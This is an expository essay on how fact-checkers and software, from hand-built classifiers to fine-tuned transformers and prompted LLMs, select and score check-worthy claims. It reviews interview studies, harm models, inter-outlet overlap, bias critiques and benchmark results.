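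Some of these criteria conflict, since both repetition and novelty count in a claim's favour. Full Fact has seen people confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases well over fifty times. The next instance will not be new, but the charity can answer it with little work because the research already exists. Fact-checkers also consider whether their checks cover the whole political spectrum. An editor can judge this only by looking at the checks together, so a program that scores claims one at a time cannot account for it.

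All 23 fact-checkers interviewed by Sehat and colleagues said they would prioritize claims that could cause physical harm, such as calls for revenge on a group or reasons to refuse a vaccine. They also worried about claims that could harm society, such as false stories about rigged elections, and several said this was because violence might follow. Most considered posts with emotional language or invented deadlines more urgent because people share them quickly. They disagreed about how much priority to give to gaps in public knowledge, such as those in the first days of a new Covid strain. Fact-checkers from places with a lot of false health information ranked these gaps high, while those from places where the main disputes were political or religious did not.

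Few interviewees had a system for weighing these factors. Colleagues discussed claims in group chats, and sometimes a senior editor decided. Money also influenced the choice. Some interviewees worked under contracts in which a social media platform paid for each completed check, and some felt pressure to choose subjects already on the front pages because those brought readers to the site. *From Public Reason to Public Health*, a study of the profession, reports that since 2016 fact-checking organisations have moved from politicians' statements to viral posts, partly because of commercial partnerships with platforms. Viral posts now account for most of the world's fact-checks.

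To make selection less improvised, Sehat and her co-authors drew up a questionnaire called FABLE, after the initials of five dimensions of urgency:

- **Fragmentation:** does the message fit a larger story, or attack trust in elections, science, the media or other people?
- **Actionability:** does it call for action, set a date, or name a person or address that somebody could attack?
- **Believability:** is good information against it hard to find, and does the source have a large following?
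- **Likelihood of spread:** do the people passing it on reach many others, and have they spread doubtful claims before?
- **Exploitativeness:** does it work on fear, or aim at children or the elderly?

FABLE produces no overall score, and one of the four experts who reviewed it warned against adding the dimensions together. Its designers argue that people can agree which of two similar claims is more urgent, for example because it is spreading faster, but have no common unit for comparing different kinds of harm. They compare a post claiming that women who take a Covid vaccine cannot get pregnant with a candidate's accusation that a rival has committed sexual assault. Neither calls for action and both are likely to spread. The vaccine post may be more believable to its audience, while the accusation bears more on democratic institutions. Which to check first depends on whether an organisation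 cares more about women's health or about a reputation and an election. Leaving this hardest comparison to the editor seems honest, but it means that the questionnaire cannot by itself rank a morning's claims.

The evidence for FABLE is limited, as its designers acknowledge. Four reviewers liked it, but nobody had yet tested it in daily work, where filling in the questionnaire would take time that fact-checkers lack. About half of the interviewees came through the team's own contacts. The team recruited around September 2021, during Covid vaccination, which may partly explain why vaccines came up so often.

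Fact-checkers' accounts of how they choose claims may differ from the choices they make. Nenno (2025) studied both in *What makes a claim checkworthy?* He interviewed ten fact-checkers from six organisations in Germany and Austria, and collected 4,959 articles that four organisations (AFP, dpa, Correctiv and Faktenfuchs) published between 2019 and 2023. He extracted 9,189 claims from the links in those articles. He started from news value theory, which tries to explain what makes editors treat an event as news.

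News factors such as timeliness and closeness to home also guided the choice of claims. Other factors were specific to fact-checking, such as whether anybody could verify the claim and what its originator intended. Reach was especially important because the fact-checkers used it to estimate how much the public needed a check. They feared, as did some of Sehat's interviewees, that checking a claim too early would spread it further. A claim can therefore have too little reach to be worth checking. The fact-checkers most wanted readers whom misinformation had unsettled but who had not yet joined a circle of conspiracy believers.

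Nenno also found that reach clearly affected decisions, partly because it can be measured. The fact-checkers discussed in meetings how relevant a claim was to people's lives, but they had no metric for it. Much of the material they checked came from alternative media, mostly when people had also shared it on social networks, where likes and shares gave a rough measure of its audience. A false story in a printed newsletter or an encrypted chat group may do as much damage but get less attention from fact-checkers because they have no figure for its reach. The links don't show how much this distorts the choice of claims, because they cover only those that the four organisations checked, not those they passed over.

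### Judging harm step by step

All of these accounts mention "potential for harm", usually without defining it. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, has tried to define it. He studied 250 inaccurate or misleading claims and compared those that had led to harm with similar ones that had not. In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) counts something as a harm only if it does real damage to a person, a group or society and others can verify the damage objectively. Injury to health, violence, distorted public policy and damage to a business all count. A mistaken belief or a passing moment of anger or fear does not count by itself.

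A fact-checker who uses the model works through three questions in order and normally stops at the first "no":

1. Would a person who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the situation?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Are those people able and motivated to act in that way, either now or after hearing the claim repeated?

The imaginary interview with a local politician includes the sentence "They have stopped testing the drinking water." Suppose the water company has closed one of its six testing stations but still tests the supply every day.

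Listeners who believe the politician will think that nobody tests their water. They will be wrong on the point that matters, so the answer to the first question is yes. If he had said that four stations were left when there were five, the mistake would have been what Cunliffe-Jones calls narrowly inaccurate, like a news report of a crash that is correct except for the type of aircraft. An accurate sentence can also get a "yes". "They have shut a testing station" is true, but if the politician doesn't mention the five that remain, listeners may still conclude that testing has ended.

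For the second question, the fact-checker names a possible harm and estimates how many people would have to believe the claim to cause it. A single household could fall ill after switching to untreated water, but a refusal to pay bills would hurt the company only if thousands of people took part. Cunliffe-Jones makes the same contrast with "Pizzagate", a false story from 2016 about a child abuse ring at a Washington restaurant. Many thousands of Americans believed it, but one believer was enough to cause harm by attacking the restaurant.

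The fact-checker then looks for signs that people believe the claim. Suppose a clip of the interview has 9,000 views, and a dozen residents reply that they now fetch water from a spring above the town. That is enough believers for some people to fall ill, but too few for a boycott. If there are no replies, the fact-checker can use the model's list of features that make a claim more credible: plausibility, ease of understanding, repetition or fit with a familiar story, emotional effect, and a source the audience trusts.

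Finally, the fact-checker considers whether residents are able and motivated to act on the claim. They can reach the spring, and worry about their children gives them a reason to use it, so the claim has a substantive potential to harm their health. If the only alternative were bottled water, they would probably just spend more on shopping. The fact-checker also asks what would happen if politicians repeated the claim for a year, since residents might then stop believing the company's genuine warnings.

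In every case, earlier research must also show that claims of this type have caused this type of harm before. Without a record of a water rumour driving people to unsafe sources, the fact-checker would have to answer that the claim has no substantive potential for harm, even if the illness is easy to imagine. This rule limits alarmism, but it also means that the model will miss any kind of harm that nobody has yet documented.

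A false claim can cause some harms even if nobody believes it. Cunliffe-Jones found cases in which a false claim damaged the mental health of somebody with earlier trauma, led people to click on a link that carried a virus, or put a wrong number into an official procedure. In such cases, fact-checkers don't need to ask how many people believe the claim.

The model is awkward to use for choosing claims because its first question assumes the claim has already been checked. In a six-month trial in 2024, Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact dealt with this by using two forms. The first has seven questions and is used before the check to judge whether a claim could do harm if it proved substantively false. The second has fourteen questions and is used after the check to reach a firmer answer. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, an account by the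 University of Westminster's media research institute, CAMRI, reports an outside review by two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They found that the short form helped fact-checkers drop inconsequential claims quickly and notice harms they had overlooked. They also warned that different people and organisations would find it hard to apply the model in the same way.

### The model applied to 112 fact checks

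Full Fact's researchers and Cunliffe-Jones next applied the longer form to 112 checks that the charity had published between January 2025 and March 2026, all of images, video, audio or text that AI had possibly produced or altered. They found that 46 of the items had substantive potential for at least one specific harm and that the other 66 had little or none.

| Result | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
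| Potential for specific harm | 46 | An image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which over 1.7 million people saw, though no such incident took place |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake picture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when American forces really had detained him |
| Nothing of consequence to act on | 19 | A picture of a supercar that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
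| Too few believers | 24 | A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and mostly sceptical replies |
| Believers unable or unwilling to act | 6 | A fake aerial video of Hurricane Melissa, which mostly convinced people far from its path |

More than half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm. A claim with a small audience can still do harm if it reaches someone powerful. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recall that in 2000 very few South Africans had heard of the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy with disastrous results.

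Full Fact's staff had to choose claims before they knew what the checks would find, and they had reasons other than harm for choosing them, so the time they spent on the 66 was not necessarily wasted. But they put harm near the top of their criteria, and they later judged that most of these choices had little potential for it. Picking out harmful claims is difficult even for experienced staff, who have much more information than a program working from the wording alone.

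The proportions do not apply to false claims in general. Full Fact does not check a random sample, and it seldom publishes an inquiry that finds nothing false. The 112 items also leave out claims like the one about Britain's growth, in which a minister misuses a real statistic. The charity stated AI's involvement without reservation in only 33 of the checks.

Nobody has yet compared the 46 forecasts with what happened. A fake image showed a woman applying stage blood to the face of an injured survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting, and it drew antisemitic abuse and threats. The researchers judged that this could have damaged the man's health but found no evidence that it had. Half of the 78 possible consequences they listed would affect a large part or the whole of society, many of them through gradual changes in attitudes. Few studies follow such changes over time, and researchers dispute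 whether misinformation has effects on that scale.

The count also depends on who made the judgements. Belief is hard to judge from replies, because people who reply to a video may be more sceptical than those who only watch it. If so, some of the 24 items with "too few believers" are in the wrong row. The team reviewed its own findings for consistency but does not report how often two people independently reached the same answer. Until somebody measures that, the split between 46 and 66 is best treated as the careful judgement of one experienced group.

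### How often two fact-checkers choose the same claims

Different organisations often choose different claims, as we would expect if check-worthiness depends on so many judgements. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker column and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. According to an appendix in Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), her sample consisted of 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post, covering statements by 2016 presidential candidates from September 2013 to November 2016. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* puts the number of shared statements at 77. The two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of them and close ratings to another 22.

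The one-in-ten overlap understates how much the two outlets agreed. PolitiFact checked far more statements than the Post (1,178 against 325), so the two lists could never have matched closely, but it checked 24% of the statements that the Post chose (77 of 325). The expected overlap also depends on how many claims were available to check. Two outlets that picked at random from a pool of N claims would share 1,178 × 325 ÷ N of them on average, which is 77 for a pool of about 5,000 and 19 for a pool of 20,000. More than twenty candidates campaigned in that race over many months, so the pool was probably well above 5,000 and the two outlets probably agreed more than chance would produce. Nobody can calculate how much more without knowing the size of the pool.

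The overlap between fact-checkers rises sharply when one outlet tries to cover everything. The Washington Post kept a running list of Donald Trump's false and misleading statements as president. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had also checked 77.4% of the false and misleading Trump statements that PolitiFact had checked. The low overlap elsewhere may therefore come more from limited staff and the vast number of claims than from different ideas of what matters.

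Lee and colleagues used software to match claims across a much larger collection of 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles, published between January 2016 and August 2022. About 6.5% had a counterpart on the other site. The low figure is less surprising for this pair, since Snopes checks many rumours unrelated to politicians.

Snopes and PolitiFact seldom contradicted each other about the claims they both checked. Of 749 matched claims, 521 had identical ratings and only one was a real contradiction. The researchers read the 228 claims with different ratings by hand and put 98 down to different rating scales, 59 to a difference of focus and 57 to claims that were similar but not the same. For instance, both sites found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the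 lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

These sites evidently differ much more in what they check than in what they conclude. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Marietta and others of three American fact-checkers, which shows that the choice of subject can matter more than the verdict. The three agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the national debt. Only PolitiFact had looked at the influence of racism, so readers of the other two would have learned nothing from them about that dispute.

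### The charge of bias

Critics of fact-checking think that fact-checkers' freedom to choose which statements to check reflects more than a shortage of staff. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers do not select statements by any method a scientist would accept. They also argue that fact-checkers treat a statement with several facts in it as a single fact and rate predictions about the future. They attribute both habits to a belief that facts are never open to interpretation.

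A hypothetical case illustrates this last objection. Two senators each make 200 factual claims in a year, including 20 false ones. A fact-checker who finds one senator more irritating checks 15 of her false claims and 5 of his. Every verdict is correct, but she ends up with three times as many "false" ratings as he does. Newspapers and voters who compare politicians by counting these ratings would wrongly conclude that she makes more false claims, when the difference comes from the fact-checker's choice of which claims to check.

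Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had repeated the selection effects they complained of by drawing examples from several outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also took the agreement between fact-checkers as a sign that their verdicts were accurate. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

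Amazeen's first point weakens the critics' evidence, but the example of the two senators shows that their objection to selection does not depend on that evidence. Agreement between fact-checkers does not help either side. The fact-checker in the example got every verdict right, and a second one could confirm all twenty without discovering that the selection was lopsided. The close match between Snopes and PolitiFact is therefore good evidence that their verdicts are consistent, but it is not evidence that either site chooses claims fairly.

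Fact-checkers can accept part of the charge without undermining their work. A tally of "false" ratings is a poor measure of a politician's honesty, whoever compiles it. But fact-checkers do not set out to measure honesty, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues themselves warn against drawing general conclusions from a set of published checks.

Whether the choice is fair is harder to settle, because it depends on the claims that fact-checkers saw and decided not to check. The Wisconsin researchers who reviewed the harm model recommended recording every claim that fact-checkers run through it, including those they judge harmless, to test its forecasts. This record would also let an outsider see whether an organisation had passed over one party's mistakes more readily than another's.

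Even with a complete record, the aim of checking the most harmful claims can conflict with the aim of political balance. If one party makes most of the harmful false claims in a given month, an editor who selects claims by harm will publish a lopsided list, but checking equal numbers from each party would mean neglecting some of the worst claims. Full Fact considers both harm and political spread, and has published no rule for what to do when they conflict.

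*Fact-checking in journalism*, a paper on how fact-checkers justify their conclusions, recommends that they openly acknowledge the subjective parts of their work, not least because AI systems can reproduce bias. Some fact-checkers hope software will reduce bias instead. A Nigerian editor told Sehat and colleagues that he most wanted selection software to remove every form of bias from editors' choices. But a program that learns from editors' past choices will start out with their biases.

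## How software scores and ranks claims

To teach a program how editors choose claims, people label example sentences as worth checking or not, and the program learns to give high scores to new sentences that resemble those labelled worth checking. Newer programs can also work from written criteria. Either way, the score is usually between 0 and 1 and estimates how well a sentence matches the labellers' judgments or the written criteria.

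### One set of scores, two uses

Suppose a program scores four sentences from the local politician's interview. It gives 0.9 to the claim that violent crime has doubled, 0.7 to the one about 300 lost nurses, 0.4 to the one about untested drinking water and 0.1 to "Thank you for having me". Sorting the sentences by score ranks them. Classification, which labels each sentence as worth checking or not, also requires a cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the program flags the first two sentences and misses the one about drinking water.

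A second program gives the same four sentences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. It ranks them in the same order, but with the same cut-off it flags all four, including the thank-you. A fact-checker who reads down the list until she runs out of time would notice no difference between the two programs. Average precision depends only on the order, so it is the same for both, while precision and recall differ. A program can therefore have a poor F1 just because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

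A program's scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that about 70% of sentences scoring 0.7 turn out to be worth checking. If a program scores everything too high by a similar amount, a fixed cut-off selects too many sentences, but the ranking barely changes. If it scores one topic too high and another too low, the ranking also becomes less accurate.

Developers also choose what the score measures. Arslan and colleagues point out that their three ClaimBuster labels can be used to train two different programs. The first detects claims, so it counts every factual sentence as a yes, check-worthy or not, while the second estimates check-worthiness and counts only the check-worthy sentences. For example, "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" should score high in the first program and low in the second.

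### ClaimBuster and its hand-made features

Hassan, Li and Tremayne trained the first ClaimBuster classifiers in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (2015). *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) described the developed system. The 2017 experiments used 8,231 of the labelled sentences, from debates up to 2012.

The program first converted each sentence into 6,615 numbers, called features. Most recorded which words the sentence contained, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere. Others gave its length, its emotional tone, how many words of each grammatical type it had, and how many people, places or organisations it named. For example, a sentence about the budget surplus that President Bush inherited has 21 words, three past-tense verbs, two number words ("five trillion") and one named person.

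The past-tense verb was the most useful single feature, because people use it to report events. Number words came second, appearing in 45% of the check-worthy sentences and 6% of the non-factual ones.

A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, then learned a boundary between the check-worthy sentences and all the others. For a new sentence it computes a signed distance f from the boundary. Platt scaling, named after its inventor, turns the distance into a probability:

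score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A·f + B))

The developers fit the constants A and B on labelled examples. Because the curve always rises from the "no" side to the "yes" side, the conversion doesn't change the order of the sentences.

Hassan and colleagues trained the program on three quarters of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeating this four times. It found 67% of the check-worthy sentences, and 72% of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy. About 94 of the 100 sentences it ranked highest were check-worthy, compared with 68% of the top 500. The program was weakest on unimportant factual sentences, with an F1 of 0.31, and these were also the hardest for people to label. Enlarging the set from 4,000 to 20,000 sentences made almost no difference, so by then the features or the labels were limiting performance, rather than the amount of data.

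The researchers also found that existing software for separating opinions from objective statements could not identify factual claims. One such program labelled 574 of 731 non-factual sentences as objective. Many sentences in a debate, such as "You remember the last time you said that?", neither express an opinion nor make a claim.

In a test on fresh material, ClaimBuster scored the roughly 22,500 sentences that candidates spoke in the 21 primary debates of the 2016 election, and the team compared the scores with what professionals chose to check. Sentences that CNN checked averaged 0.43, against 0.26 for the rest, and PolitiFact's figures were almost the same. The average checked sentence therefore fell below the 0.5 cut-off, yet 1,260 sentences scored above it, while CNN published 224 verdicts and PolitiFact 118. Used as a yes-or-no filter, ClaimBuster would have flagged several times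 more sentences than either outlet could handle and still missed many of the claims they chose. Its scores were still clearly better than nothing for deciding what to read first.

### Models that learn their own features

Counting past-tense verbs gives the same result for "We cut taxes" and "We had lunch", so researchers moved to transformers, neural networks that represent each word based on the words around it. BERT, a transformer from Google, first trains by guessing hidden words in a very large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it, training it further on a few thousand labelled sentences until it predicts their labels, without having to decide in advance which features matter.

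Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, compared three generations of software on 2,602 sentences from seven political speeches. Full Fact's 2018 detector, which fed a ready-made numerical summary of each sentence into a simple classifier, reached a mean average precision of 0.267. A neural network by Hansen and colleagues reached 0.302, and a fine-tuned BERT model reached 0.330.

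The gain was larger in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024). On 1,032 ClaimBuster sentences from debates, a support vector machine that used only word counts had an F1 of 0.80 on the check-worthy class, and BERT had 0.94. On 251 tweets about Covid, the scores were 0.35 and 0.47. Both methods scored at least twice as high on the debates as on the tweets, a larger difference than the one between the two methods.

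### Written criteria in place of training examples

If a newsroom's editors change their minds about what deserves a check, somebody has to label thousands of sentences again to retrain a fine-tuned model. With an LLM, an editor could in principle just rewrite a paragraph of instructions. Majer and Šnajder tested this by giving LLMs the guidelines that researchers had written for human annotators.

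The prompts had four levels of detail. The shortest asked only whether the sentence contained a check-worthy claim. The next named the task and the possible labels, the third added explanations, and the fourth added examples from the guidelines. The table gives F1 scores on the check-worthy class for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, with BERT for comparison.

| Test sentences | Bare question | Labels named | Labels explained | With examples | Fine-tuned BERT |
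|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential debates | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Tweets about Covid | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Companies' environmental claims | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| News articles about Covid | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.77, on a different test set |

More detailed instructions improved results on the debates but worsened them on the environmental claims. The bare question worked best for the news articles, probably because the guidelines for that dataset never mention check-worthiness and cover only whether a sentence belongs to one of four Covid topics. An editor therefore can't assume that longer instructions will work better, and needs some labelled sentences to test them.

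Majer and Šnajder also tried adding context, since check-worthiness may depend on who is speaking and when. On the debates, giving GPT-4 Turbo the four preceding sentences lowered its F1 from 0.93 to 0.87. Giving it the speaker's name, party and title instead left F1 about level, at 0.92. Only the smallest model in the study, Llama 3 8B, clearly gained from the speaker details. The labels may explain why context helped so little. ClaimBuster's coders could click a button to see the preceding sentences, but did so only about 14% of the time. Because they judged most sentences in isolation, context gives a program little help in reproducing their labels.

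The researchers ranked claims by the probability that an LLM assigned to the answer "yes". GPT-4 Turbo's average precision was 0.95 on the debates and 0.55 on the tweets, though nine of the ten tweets it ranked highest were worth checking.

The debate results probably overstate how well the models perform. The 1,032 sentences were the ones on which three experts had agreed, so the difficult cases were missing. ClaimBuster had also been public for years, and the two OpenAI models led Llama by much more on it than on the other data. Majer and Šnajder suspect that the OpenAI models were trained on the sentences and their labels.

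### Correcting a score with its neighbours

Running a large language model on every sentence that a newsroom takes in is slow and expensive, while small models make more mistakes. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) propose a way to correct a small model's scores, called nearest neighbour prediction-powered inference (NN-PPI). The work comes from the fact-checking company Factiverse and two universities.

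The method needs a store of sentences that people have already labelled, with 1 for check-worthy and 0 for not. The language model scores all of them once. When a new sentence arrives, the model scores it too, and a search program finds the k labelled sentences closest to it in meaning. For each of these neighbours, the program subtracts the model's score from the human label, and it adds the average difference to the new score:

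corrected score = c + (1/k) × Σ (Yⱼ − cⱼ)

Here c is the model's score for the new sentence, Yⱼ the human label of neighbour j and cⱼ the model's score for that neighbour. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to "Our schools are the pride of this region", and the store contains these three neighbours:

| Labelled neighbour | Human label Y | Model's score c | Y − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our schools are among the best anywhere. | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
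| We must give every child a good school. | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| We have hired 400 teachers in two years. | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The differences add up to −1.4, so their average is −0.47 and the corrected score is 0.8 − 0.47 = 0.33. The sentence falls below the cut-off because the model has scored similar boasts about schools too high.

The corrected score can also be written as the neighbours' average label plus the amount by which the model's score for the new sentence exceeds its average score for the neighbours. In the example, that is 0.33 + (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.33. If the model gives every sentence the same score, the second term is zero and the corrected score is just the neighbours' average label.

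Amatya and colleagues tested the method on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, of which 725 were check-worthy. They drew the neighbours from 1,314 sentences from the 2012 debates. The LLMs received written criteria and six examples. The table gives the results with ten neighbours. The last two rows are calculated from the class sizes and show what a program would score without reading the sentences.

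| Program | Weighted F1, original | Weighted F1, corrected | Check-worthy F1, original | Check-worthy F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned by the company | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google, small) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 270M (Google, very small) | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
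| Vote among the neighbours, no model | 0.71 | n/a | 0.54 | n/a |
| Flagging nothing | 0.62 | n/a | 0 | n/a |
| Flagging everything | 0.11 | n/a | 0.42 | n/a |

Gemma 3 4B's weighted F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.76, the largest gain among the models that had worked at all, but it started very low. The model had flagged 66% of the sentences when only 26% were check-worthy, so it scored worse than a program that flags nothing. A vote among the neighbours, with no language model, reaches 0.71, and Gemma's own scores add the last 0.05. On the check-worthy class, the one that matters to a fact-checker, the corrected model is only slightly ahead of the vote. Gemma 3 270M had flagged practically everything, and its corrected score comes almost entirely from the neighbours.

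Weighted F1 also makes the large models look better than they are, because nearly three quarters of the sentences belong to the easier "no" class. The number of mistakes of each kind can be calculated from the published F1 values and the class sizes. By this calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 400 sentences, about 350 of them correctly, but missed about 370 of the 725 that the coders had marked. GPT-5.2 flagged more and missed about 275. With the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 220 but raised more false alarms. That is a substantial change for a fact-checker, but weighted F1 changed by less than 0.03.

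The model may have scored the missed sentences just under 0.5, in which case its ranked list would still be good and only the cut-off would be wrong. Or it may have scored them near zero because it was following different criteria from ClaimBuster's coders. The prompt put high-stakes claims with numbers or studies at the top and told the model to reject predictions and slogans, whereas the coders judged whether the public would want to know if a sentence was true. Amatya and colleagues report no ranking measures, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

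Majer and Šnajder tested GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.93 on ClaimBuster, on the sentences on which experts agreed. The 2026 test used everything the candidates said in the 2016 debates, including ambiguous sentences, so its results do not show that LLMs have become worse since then. Models newer than the two tested may well do better on it, but some of the remaining error comes from the labels.

The correction rightly raised Gemma 3 4B's score for "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" from 0.10 to 0.80. But it lowered the score for "I have no loans from Russia" from 0.30 to −0.33, although the coders had marked that sentence check-worthy. Sentences from the 2012 debates gave little sign that a candidate's loans from Russia would matter four years later. The correction also lowered a correct score of 0.80 for a sentence describing African-American communities as "being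 decimated", because the nearest labelled sentences were mostly not check-worthy. Corrected scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as the −0.33 does, so they are not probabilities.

Each corrected score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which is wide when the neighbours disagree. For the boast about schools, it would be about half a point either way, too wide to be conclusive. On average, though, the intervals are too narrow. In the ClaimBuster test, only 65% of them contained the correct label with three neighbours, and only 47% with ten. Amatya and colleagues recommend using them only to compare how uncertain the scores are.

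The method may appeal to editors most because they could update it by labelling a few new sentences, without retraining anything, but the researchers have not yet tested this. They repeated the main experiment on a second collection, the English part of CheckThat! 2024, where Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.69 to 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.86 to 0.90. But the training half of that collection has 22,501 sentences, the same number that ClaimBuster's paid coders labelled. The two collections almost certainly share most of their sentences, so the second test adds less evidence than it seems to. If they do, the company's fine-tuned model, which was trained on both, may also have been trained on the 2016 sentences used to test it, despite the researchers' precautions.

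### Why another comparison favours fine-tuned models

Six months earlier, a much larger comparison had found the opposite. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy, and divided them evenly between formal writing and informal posts. They fine-tuned three transformer models and asked 15 LLMs the same yes-or-no question without any training or examples (a zero-shot test). The two best fine-tuned models were right 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the best LLM, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

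| | Amatya and colleagues | Hyben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthy share of the test | 26% | About 50% |
| Source of the unworthy examples | Other sentences from the same debates | Wikipedia, earlier datasets and machine translations |
| Instructions to the LLMs | Criteria, six examples, a score from 0 to 1 | Criteria or reasoning steps, no examples, yes or no |
| LLMs | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and small Gemma models | 15 older models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
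| Best fine-tuned model | Weighted F1 of 0.79 | Accuracy of 92% |
| Best LLM without correction | Weighted F1 of 0.84 | Accuracy of 79% |

Older models and bare instructions account for part of the 13-point difference between the best LLM and the best fine-tuned models. Changing only the prompt, to lead the model through a list of steps, raised Claude 3.5 Haiku from 59% to 75% but lowered GPT-4.1 from 73% to 65%. Both shifts are comparable to that difference.

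The origin of the examples probably matters more. None of the datasets that Hyben and colleagues merged contained formal texts that were not worth checking, so they took sentences from Wikipedia and labelled them all unworthy, reasoning that an encyclopedia contains common knowledge. The check-worthy formal texts came from fact-checking organisations. A fine-tuned model can score well on such data by learning to distinguish a fact-checker's phrasing from an encyclopedia's, and the best one was right 97% of the time on the formal half. An LLM without that training has no way to guess that a Wikipedia sentence about a war or a vaccine is labelled unworthy.

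The informal half has a similar problem. In 11 of the 16 languages, the merged datasets had no informal unworthy posts, so the researchers machine-translated English ones. In those languages, a model could learn to recognise translated text. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models did best in Portuguese, French and German (96 to 98%), where all the informal unworthy posts were translations, and worst in Arabic (about 80%), where there were many original ones. Hyben and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how people express claims in different languages, and report checks that found little bias from translation. Their explanation may be right, but a test restricted to original posts would be more convincing.

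An older result warrants the same caution. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga describe a BERT model that separated claims from other sentences with an F1 of 98%, but the claims came from one dataset and the other sentences from Wikipedia passages without a citation.

Fine-tuned models are very good at reproducing labels when the new texts come from the same sources as their training examples, which is an advantage for an organisation with years of its own labelled material. MultiCW does not show that they detect check-worthiness itself better than an LLM does. In the debates, where worthy and unworthy sentences came from the same speakers, two newer LLMs given a page of criteria outperformed the fine-tuned model.

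### A missing label

Wright and Augenstein treat a Wikipedia sentence with a citation as an example of something that needs evidence, and a sentence without one as undecided, since an editor may not have added a source yet. They argue that much check-worthiness data has the same form. When a fact-checking organisation checks a sentence from a debate, that is good evidence that the sentence was worth checking, but the journalists may have skipped other sentences either because they found them trivial or because they ran out of time.

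An ordinary classifier treats every ignored sentence as a "no". Positive-unlabelled learning treats it as unknown. The method assumes that every labelled sentence is truly check-worthy and that each check-worthy sentence has the same chance, c, of receiving a label. The researchers first train a classifier to predict p, the probability that a sentence has a label, and estimate c as the average p on sentences known to have one. For a sentence without a label, the probability that it is check-worthy all the same is then

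w = ((1 − c) ÷ c) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

If half of all check-worthy sentences get a label (c = 0.5) and the classifier gives an unlabelled sentence p = 0.4, then w = 1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67. A second classifier trains on two copies of that sentence, a "yes" with weight 0.67 and a "no" with weight 0.33. Wright and Augenstein added a step that turns the unlabelled sentences most likely to be check-worthy into full "yes" examples until the share of positives matches the estimated share for the whole collection.

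This raised F1 slightly on two kinds of text, from 0.810 to 0.818 for finding Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, and from 0.65 to about 0.67 for finding Twitter rumours about news events that the model had not seen in training. Repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.01, so the Wikipedia gain is barely distinguishable from chance. On political speeches, the method lowered BERT's MAP from 0.33 to 0.27 with the added step and to 0.19 without it.

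To find out why, two people relabelled the 100 sentences that the model ranked highest in each collection, judging only whether each one made a checkable assertion. On Wikipedia and Twitter, their answers mostly matched the original labels. On the speeches, only about a third of the sentences they judged checkable had a label. In one speech, a boast that unemployment was the lowest "in so many decades" had no label, but a sentence about new unemployment claims being near a fifty-year low did.

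The method probably failed on the speeches for two reasons. Journalists prefer to label claims that look false or that their readers are arguing about, so the assumption that every check-worthy sentence has an equal chance of being labelled does not hold. The test also used the same incomplete labels as the training, so some of the fall in MAP may come from the scoring rather than from worse choices.

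Wright and Augenstein's relabelling proves less than their paper's title suggests. They define a check-worthy claim as "an assertion about the world that is checkable", which is the definition of a factual claim. They show that journalists leave many checkable sentences unlabelled, but not that those sentences were worth checking, and some surely were not.

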